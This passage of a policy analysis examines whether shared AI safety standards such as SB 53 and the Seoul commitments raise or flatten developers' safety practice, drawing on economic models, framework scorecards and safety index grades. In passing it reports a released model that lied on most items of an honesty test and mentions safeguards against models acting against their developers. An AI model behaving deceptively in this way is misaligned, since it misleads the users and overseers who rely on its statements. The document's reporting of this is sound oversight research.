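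Voters, activists and officials seem to respond as the firms in the model hope. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. By that logic, a shared pledge such as the Seoul commitments should reduce pressure for legislation more than a single company's policy would.

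Maxwell and colleagues don't model what happens after a law passes, but their reasoning suggests how a law could lower safety practice. Suppose the law requires a cut of 3 units, and legislators then turn to other subjects, so that a second campaign would cost consumers $9 million. They could gain at most 7 more units from it, which isn't worth the cost. Firms can then cut only the required 3 units, half of what they cut before the law, without provoking another campaign.

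The result reverses if the law makes campaigning cheaper. If a campaign cost $2 million, firms would have to cut 8 units to keep consumers from campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that something like this happened after 1987, when a federal law made companies report their toxic releases to the public. SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law, so it could give campaigners the information they need to demand more.

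The American AI floor isn't settled yet, since Illinois added its audit requirement less than ten months after California acted. A federal law that barred states from requiring more would settle it more firmly. If the threat of regulation affects voluntary safety work, that work should increase while a strict bill is pending and decline after a mild one passes, a pattern that commercial pressure alone wouldn't produce.

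### Precise promises are riskier than vague ones

SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise less. The two developers below and their chances of a penalty are invented.

| | Precise developer | Vague developer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | To test for biological misuse for 30 days before each release | To test for an appropriate period before each release |
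| Actual testing | 12 days | 12 days |
| What California must prove | That 12 is less than 30 | That 12 days was not appropriate |
| Assumed chance of a penalty | 80% | 10% |
| Expected cost at the $1 million maximum | $800,000 | $100,000 |

The safety lapse is the same, but the precise developer expects to pay eight times as much. If it also said publicly that it had followed its framework, that could be another violation, unless it said so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It could avoid both problems by testing for 30 days, by rewriting its promise to match the vague developer's, or by promising 10 days and still testing for 12.

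Enforcement may widen the gap. ARI notes that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A journalist can spot a missed deadline much more easily than an inappropriate one. The company may also worry about lawsuits in addition to the state's penalty. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, says consumers could use published disclosures as evidence when suing over deceptive trade practices.

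Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes two disputes that resemble the example. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the rate was above 50%.

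OpenAI's case was harder to judge. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement was ambiguously worded and applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The critics found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the question before release.

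Anthropic has responded to SB 53 by keeping two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. The split suggests that legal liability influences what a company promises, but it also lets the company make stricter promises in the voluntary policy without making each of them enforceable. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

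State laws limit how vague a developer can safely be. The law firm ZwillGen advises that companies may have to make existing policies more specific to comply with SB 53, and New York requires developers to cover its framework topics "in detail". Less ambitious promises can also be more honest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on a revision of Anthropic's voluntary policy, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

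If lawyers are driving the change, numbers and deadlines should disappear from legally binding frameworks after a law takes effect and remain longer in voluntary ones. This would not prove that safety practice had declined, because the developer with vague commitments in the example tests for as long as the one with precise commitments. More useful evidence would be how long companies test and which safeguards they use.

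### Compliance as a defence in court

A developer may exceed the floor because it fears a lawsuit. Suppose an extra safety programme costs $5 million and cuts the chance of losing a $100 million case from 10% to 4%. The programme saves an expected $6 million, which is more than it costs. Now suppose courts treat compliance with the floor as strong evidence of reasonable care. Compliance alone cuts the chance of losing to 3%, and adding the programme cuts it only to 2%. The programme now saves an expected $1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

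SB 53 doesn't create such a defence. Complying with it doesn't relieve a company of its duties under other laws or limit anyone's existing legal rights. The legislature stated that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A plaintiff could cite this to argue that publishing and following a framework isn't enough.

A shared floor could still influence liability, because a defendant in an ordinary American negligence case can usually offer compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care. A court can nevertheless find that the defendant should have done more. The argument that the floor becomes the ceiling would gain support if courts dismissed claims mainly because a developer had complied, or if insurers stopped charging less for safeguards above the floor. Judgments against compliant developers would weaken the argument.

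### Compliance work displaces other safety work

SB 53 requires large developers to review their framework every year, publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months. They must also run an anonymous reporting channel for employees and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This work may take up time that engineers could otherwise spend looking for new ways to break safeguards.

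Displacing other safety work with compliance work lowers safety only if the company can't hire enough extra people and the work it gives up is more valuable than the compliance work. If compliance needs five people, a safety team of 40 loses an eighth of its staff, while a team of ten loses half. Displacement could therefore hurt small teams more than the largest ones, so it is a better argument against burdensome floors in general than an explanation of why leaders in safety would lower their standards.

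SB 53 limits the burden in several ways. Its framework duties apply only to large developers, which can usually afford more staff. A developer can also meet the reporting duty with the system card it already publishes with a model, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. And some compliance work is safety work, since a company must do a risk assessment before summarising it. Detecting whether compliance displaces safety work would require staffing records from before and after the law. A fall in the number of tests per model while compliance teams grew would be strong evidence of displacement.

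### When firms compete on quantity

Valletti's finding that a mild minimum standard lowers total welfare doesn't support the ceiling argument, because welfare can fall without the leader's quality falling. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that welfare falls because both firms earn less and their loss exceeds the gain to buyers. The leader still has a reason to raise its quality, as in Ronnen's model.

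Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, give a numerical example that adds pollution to Valletti's model. Leaving out the pollution damage gives these results for the original model:

| | No floor | With floor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's quality | 0.0902 | 0.0992 | +10% |
| Leader's quality | 0.2519 | 0.2523 | +0.15% |
| Gain to buyers | 0.0402 | 0.0411 | +2.3% |
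| Combined profits | 0.0222 | 0.0209 | −5.7% |
| Total welfare | 0.0624 | 0.0620 | −0.5% |

The leader improves so little that the result comes close to Boccard and Wauthy's conclusion that the incentive to raise quality disappears. Welfare falls only because the calculation leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers. When Lambertini and Tampieri include the damage from pollution, the same floor raises welfare slightly, from 0.00975 to 0.00981. AI safety standards exist largely to protect people outside the market, so Valletti's welfare result is a weak argument against them.

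In other models, a floor does lower the leader's quality. In Garella's model, the leader loses customers when the laggard improves, so a fixed investment in quality earns it less. With one set of values that fits the model, a floor that raises the laggard's quality from 0.156 to 0.25 lowers the leader's from 0.356 to 0.344.

A third firm can have a similar effect. Pezzino describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. The floor raises the weakest firm's quality, and the middle firm improves to stay ahead. The leader then has a closer rival, finds top quality less profitable, and lowers its own quality. When the three firms compete on quantity instead, Pezzino finds that the leader improves slightly and the middle firm gets worse.

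Competition among AI developers has features of both kinds, since they cut prices to win customers but can't serve more customers than their computing capacity allows. The models therefore don't show whether a floor would make the leading developer slightly safer or slightly less safe. Where they predict a decline, the leader's quality falls only part of the way towards the floor.

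## How far developers differ under the same commitments

Shared minimum standards may change only what developers write, in which case they would neither raise nor flatten safety practice. Every company would publish a safety framework with the expected headings, but testing and safeguards would vary as much as before.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect but keep them separate from daily work, which is known as decoupling. An AI developer could appoint a safety officer, define a capability threshold and list its tests, then release each model on the date its sales team had already chosen. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as governments and customers reward the written policy and can't inspect the work.

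Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who study regulation in the European Union, are more hopeful about variety. In what they call experimentalist governance, members agree on a broad goal and each tries its own way of reaching it. If nobody yet knows the best test for biological misuse, five companies trying different tests may find it sooner than if they all used one picked by a regulator. But members learn from these trials only if they report their results in a form that others can compare, someone reviews the comparison, and there is a duty to revise both the members' practices and the shared minimum standard in response.

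Differences between companies' written frameworks are consistent with both decoupling and experimentalism. A gap between what a company writes and what it does would be evidence of decoupling, while a change in the rules after someone compared the results would be evidence of experimentalism.

### Shared headings, unequal promises

The twelve published frameworks have many of the nine elements on METR's list in common. Eleven address the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and nine cover how often to test. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's framework is an exception, as it concentrates on matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

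Counting headings doesn't show how much each company has promised under them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for SaferAI, a research organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured but incomplete approach and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

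The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, and risk analysis covers how it sets thresholds and decides how much risk to accept. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
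| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
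| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Every peer's best provision | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, yet the highest score is more than four times the lowest. The scores contrast most sharply with METR's counts on the security of model weights. xAI is among the eleven companies that address it, but says in its framework only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Stelling and colleagues gave its security measures 0%. Amazon spends nearly three pages on the subject, names its encryption standards and scores 74%. All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, with scores from 10% to 40%. No company sets a precise target for these safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a filter.

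The bottom row shows that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision of any peer on every criterion. That is almost three times the median and 17 points above Anthropic's score, which suggests that the companies have specified different things rather than simply being ahead of or behind one another. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For example, G42 scores 90% for its management risk committee, while ten of the other eleven companies score zero.

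The true figure is probably a little above 51%, because the published best-of-all score for risk analysis seems too low. It is 28%, the same as OpenAI's own score, although Meta and G42 beat OpenAI on some criteria in that group. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, so an error of four points there would move the overall figure by one point.

An experimentalist would find this variety encouraging because developers can copy each other's best provisions. How easily they can do so depends on the subject. In governance, the best provisions from all the companies together would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that boards, risk officers and internal audits are familiar from banking and aviation, but that AI companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together score low, perhaps because nobody has worked out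 the methods. A regulator could raise minimum standards for governance now by requiring what some companies already promise. For risk analysis, a regulator would have less to require, and trials would be more useful.

### From documents to conduct

Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience, which they describe as aspirational, so the low scores shouldn't be taken as grades for safety. They also had to judge how important each criterion was, and different weights could change the order of companies with similar totals. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, was the lead author of the ideal, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study discloses the link with G42 and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

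A more basic limit is that the study scored only frameworks, so a careless company with a good drafting team would outscore a careful one that writes little. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scoring could not have detected this small, clear case of decoupling. It also could not distinguish good thresholds from bad ones, because a company earns credit for defining a dangerous level of capability even if it sets the level too high to catch anything.

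The ranking can change with the evidence considered. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Developers whose models are far from any danger threshold can also make strong promises more easily, because a promise to stop development at that threshold doesn't restrict them yet. Stelling and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why smaller developers lead on so many criteria.

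The study is good evidence that a common pledge didn't make companies' promises alike, but it is weak evidence about how much their conduct differs. Their conduct could differ more or less than their promises do.

### One danger in five frameworks

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers largely agree on the central question about biological weapons: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use one. The Forum found slight variations on that threshold in the frameworks of six member companies.

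The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with the frameworks of Meta and Microsoft. For those two, the thresholds are the ones METR recorded in December 2025. The other details come from Stelling and colleagues and from *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) published at Oxford.

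| Company and version | Threshold | Test | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon; a second level covers novel weapons | Not fixed in advance; a Risk Report every three to six months gives the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Filters, access controls, attack testing and security at least as strong as today's; wider coverage at the second level |
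| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices with a known threat. Critical: help for experts with a novel one, or production without human help | Evaluations, collected in a Capabilities Report | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower level covers significant harm | "Early warning evaluations", with alerts meant to go off before a model reaches the severe level | An "appropriate governance function" | Safeguards and a risk assessment before outside release; at the severe level, also a written safety case and stronger security for weights |
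| Meta, December 2025 | Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario such as a small unskilled group completing complex laboratory work | Assessment against each scenario | A leadership team | Stop development, withhold the model or release it, depending on the level |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Four levels, based on the user's skill and on whether the threat is known or novel | A check for warning signs, then a deeper assessment if it finds any | Designated senior executives | Safeguards, then a second assessment before a decision on release |

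Small differences in wording can change how developers rate the same model. Suppose a new model lets a biology graduate make a known pathogen far more easily than the tools of 2021 did, but a free rival model already gives the same help. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so it would rate this one High. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, so the model could cross its threshold too, although the company may consider the rival's safeguards when deciding how much remaining risk to accept. Meta wouldn't rate the model critical, because it doesn't uniquely enable anything. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, covers help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so the free rival could keep the new model below it.

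Companies also use the same labels for different levels of capability. If a model significantly lowered the barriers for someone with no scientific training to make and use a known pathogen, Microsoft would call it Critical. OpenAI would call it High, since its Critical level requires a novel threat or a model that can carry out the work without human help. A customer who saw "High" in both companies' reports might assume the models were equally dangerous.

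The thresholds also differ on well-funded teams trying to invent a new pathogen. Anthropic's second level applies when a model can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers experts who develop highly dangerous novel threats. Google DeepMind's thresholds concern actors with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only a well-funded team of experts might not reach them.

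Developers can also interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful" differently. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it isn't clear whether OpenAI's High threshold means enabling one in 10,000 novices or all of them. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement here and that this makes consistent comparison harder.

No common test settles the matter. The Forum lists five kinds of task that could indicate danger:

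- scientific reasoning about possible threats
- help with acquiring materials and equipment
- help with design and formulation
- help with release
- independent biological research

It recommends weighing several sources of evidence together, but adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Anthropic likewise doesn't specify in detail beforehand which tests will be decisive, and warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Two companies could therefore examine the same model, follow their frameworks honestly and reach opposite conclusions, which would make practice scattered without any decoupling.

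In all five companies, management makes the decision. The main difference is how easily an outsider could tell who was responsible. Anthropic names two posts as responsible, and also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision. Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that decides. The companies also differ in when they require safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level calls for them during development. At Google DeepMind, a model that crosses a biological threshold needs deployment safeguards only before external release, so the company can use it internally and develop it further without them.

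A developer's main safety framework isn't always the text that a state can enforce. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, with some internal practices that go beyond the law. It wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "baseline legal requirements" and serve as its official framework in California. As with Anthropic's two documents, anyone comparing developers has to decide whether to look at what a company says it does or at what it can be fined for not doing.

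### What the thresholds leave out

Developers' thresholds would be easier to compare if each one specified an amount of risk, as standards in other industries often do. Aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A regulator can hold two aircraft makers to that limit even if their designs and tests are completely different.

Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management. Under these standards, an organisation should judge a risk by its likelihood and the severity of its consequences. The AI frameworks mostly use capability as a substitute and don't explain how a test result translates into likelihood or severity. Ziosi and colleagues also found little justification for where companies had set their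 thresholds. It was unclear whether two levels with similar names represented equal risk, even within one company.

Numerical risk limits would let a regulator compare developers. Suppose one developer accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model contributes to 10,000 deaths, and another accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that its model contributes to 1,000 deaths. Both limits amount to ten expected deaths a year, so a regulator could treat them as equal on that measure or decide that it cares more about the larger disaster. It can make neither judgement if one company writes "significantly help" and the other writes "meaningful uplift". But an estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic might be little more than a guess, and a falsely precise number would be no improvement on vague wording.

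The standards also describe a procedure for finding risks, whereas the AI frameworks mostly start from a fixed list. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in their larger sample of twelve companies, where eight scored 0% for a process to identify unknown risks before release and the other four scored 10%. If all the developers work from similar lists, the differences between their practices won't help with a danger that none of the lists includes.

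The frameworks are ahead of the standards in some respects. Some use an early test that takes little effort to decide when a model needs a deeper one, and some provide for outsiders to attack the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk standards rarely include either practice. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, a long time in this field. This supports the experimentalist view, since companies have developed useful methods that a uniform rule based on existing standards would probably have left out.

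### Whether developers can learn from the differences

Comparable reporting is the condition for experimentalism that is furthest from being met. Each company still chooses its own tests and baselines under both the state laws and the EU Code, so readers can't compare results across companies even when the reports have matching headings.

METR and SaferAI have both compared the companies' policies, but neither can inspect a company's internal work or order it to change anything. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Anthropic's score was for a version of its policy from May 2025. Its current policy partly addresses this point by allowing external reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish their criticisms, as long as they protect confidential information. It requires such a review only in certain cases, such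 as when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information from the public version. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

The duty to revise looks strongest on paper, because every framework has an update clause and California requires large developers to review theirs each year. But developers may revise a framework because they have learned something or because the change is convenient, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone. Stelling and colleagues followed two companies that changed their frameworks during the study. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and Google DeepMind replaced a numerical example of dangerous acceleration in AI research (twice the earlier rate) with the phrase "substantially accelerating". Neither company explained why.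 Google DeepMind's next revision tightened its framework by tracking some risks earlier and raising the security standard for misuse, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

An explanation doesn't always settle the question either. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it recorded that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may well be a sensible lesson from experience, but a company that wanted to test less often could have given the same reason. A reviewer with access to both rounds of tests could judge whether the longer interval had improved them.

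A change to one company's framework, even a well-explained one, doesn't change the shared minimum standard. In Sabel and Zeitlin's system, someone must take what worked at one company and require it of the others. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of who must comply. The EU Code comes closer to Sabel and Zeitlin's system because of its state-of-the-art requirement.

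SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed, so its scores can be used to test whether developers are learning. If developers are copying what works, the median score should rise from 18% towards 51%, and governance should improve first because there are already examples to copy. If scores rise but companies don't change how long they test or which safeguards they use, that would suggest decoupling.

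## Whether the developers that did least have improved

To judge whether a shared minimum standard improved anyone's safety practice, we need to know what the weakest developers did before it, which a comparison of safety frameworks at a single date leaves out. The Seoul commitments allow a before-and-after test, at least for documents, because they set a deadline. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

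### Who published a framework, and when

Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts them by whether they have published a framework. The dates of the first four frameworks below come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's list seems to be in order of publication, so Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI probably published theirs in February or March 2025. Most dates for later versions come from METR's *Published company policies* and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

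| Signatory | First safety framework | Main later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, May 2025, February 2026; separate legal document in December 2025 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025; separate legal document in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | September 2025, April 2026 |
| Magic | July 2024 | – |
| Naver | 2024 | – |
| Meta | February 2025 | July 2025, April 2026 |
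| Cohere, G42 | February 2025 | – |
| xAI | February or March 2025 | August 2025 |
| Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA | February or March 2025 | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | – |
| IBM, Samsung | None on severe risks | – |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither document as a framework for severe risks.

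*A Grading Rubric* counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024. METR (2025) counted twelve the following March and still twelve in December. Seven companies published within about six weeks of the deadline, and no others did for the rest of the year. If customers or rivals had been the main influence, the dates would probably have been more spread out. The EU was also drafting its Code of Practice, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the second draft already called for a safety framework. But the EU's duties didn't apply until August 2025, so they don't explain a rush in February.

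The deadline is a better explanation of when the seven companies published than of why they did. Some might have published later anyway, and companies willing to sign the pledge were probably more willing than most to write a framework. The pledge also often failed. Three signatories had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and of the other 17, nine have published one and eight have not.

A company could also publish something without keeping the promise. The Midas Project (2025) assessed the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and judged that ten, including Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge publicly. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, but the low scores that Stelling and colleagues later gave also suggest that many of the new frameworks committed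 companies to little.

### Chinese developers and companies that never signed

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) has published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign at Seoul, have none either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Twelve of the other 17 signatories published one.

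In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a pledge of their own to assess their models' safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Chinese regulations also require providers of public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release, though Zhang and colleagues say these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A Chinese developer can therefore do a lot of required testing without testing for biological weapons risks or publishing a threshold.

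Outsiders can see little of what these companies do about severe risks. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but hasn't released the results.

Apple is the clearest American case. It signed earlier commitments to the White House but not the Seoul ones, and it isn't on METR's list of companies with safety frameworks.

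### What happened when California's law took effect

No second wave of first-time publishers followed when SB 53 began to apply on 1 January 2026, because few of the companies it covers had yet to publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, and the five it names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) had all published by March 2025.

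Companies that already had frameworks wrote additional documents or revised the old ones. Anthropic published its compliance document on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the company as the first major developer to set out its plans. OpenAI published its California framework on 28 May 2026 and uses the same document as its public summary under the EU Code. This is unusually direct evidence that law caused a company to publish a document, although nobody can separate California's influence from the EU's. Meta and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in April 2026. The most recent xAI framework in the evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June dated from August 2025.

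The voluntary minimum standard with a deadline brought in new publishers, while California's binding one mainly changed what existing publishers wrote. The difference reflects whom California's law covers more than the relative strength of pledges and laws.

### What companies could show under the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what companies had done instead of assessing their written plans. The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights and helping people identify AI-generated content.

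Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got no point if Wang and colleagues found no such document. The researchers didn't use press reports or leaks.

The sixteen companies averaged 53% of the 30 possible points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on the three indicators for the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They did best on measures for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, according to a summary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

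The security score probably understates what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also develop hardly any models, so they have few weights to protect. But a government would have had the same trouble as Wang and colleagues finding out whether the promise had changed anything, because the commitments included no way to check.

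Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA were among the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security. Their safety frameworks, published within three months of the study's cut-off date, all address it. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted companies that had previously shown nothing on the subject to make a written statement, but these statements don't establish whether their security improved.

The study can't show improvement over time either, since it has no scores from before July 2023. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. They had longer to act, but they were also larger developers, and the White House may have approached the best-prepared companies first. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

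### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies about twice a year, so its index is the closest thing to a repeated measurement. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), against fixed descriptions of good practice rather than against other companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

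The table compares the summer results with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous winter. The last two columns show the grades for risk assessment (the tests companies had carried out) and for the quality of their safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
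| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B to C+ | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | B to C+ | C+, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+, unchanged | C+ to C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D to D+ | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D+ to F | D-, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D to F | F to D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D to D- | D+ to D |
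| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D to F | F, unchanged |
| Mistral | No grade | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The five companies that scored lowest in the winter did worse in the summer, when their average fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Among the eight companies in both editions, the lowest score fell from 0.98 to 0.47 while the highest barely changed, so the gap between them widened from 1.69 points to 2.19.

Part of the decline could come from changes to the index. The institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. These don't explain much of xAI's fall, because xAI had an F in that domain both times. Meta's overall score rose even though its current harms grade fell from D+ to D-. Three companies dropped to an F in the risk assessment domain, which kept the same six indicators.

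A change in the graders is harder to rule out. One expert joined the panel, and Anthropic and OpenAI also scored lower on risk assessment, so the panel may have become stricter or may have expected more as models became more capable. Outsiders can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Small changes in grades mean little in any case, since a difference of 0.03 points was enough to lower OpenAI's letter grade.

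Missing information also lowers grades. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, although it had answered recent editions, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

The institute also has its own position. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. With equal weights, those two would decide only about 3% of the overall score, so they can't account for the gap between the top and the bottom. The choice of what to measure matters more. A group less worried about extinction might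 not have given a sixth of the score to "existential safety", where six of the nine companies got an F.

### Tests and safeguards at the weaker companies

Meta is the best example of a weak developer that improved. Its April 2026 framework explains in more detail how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and adds loss of control to the risks it covers, although the reviewers say Meta also weakened its pledge to pause. They also found that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations. Its programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws now covers catastrophic risks. Meta still published no tests for manipulation, and the reviewers thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate.

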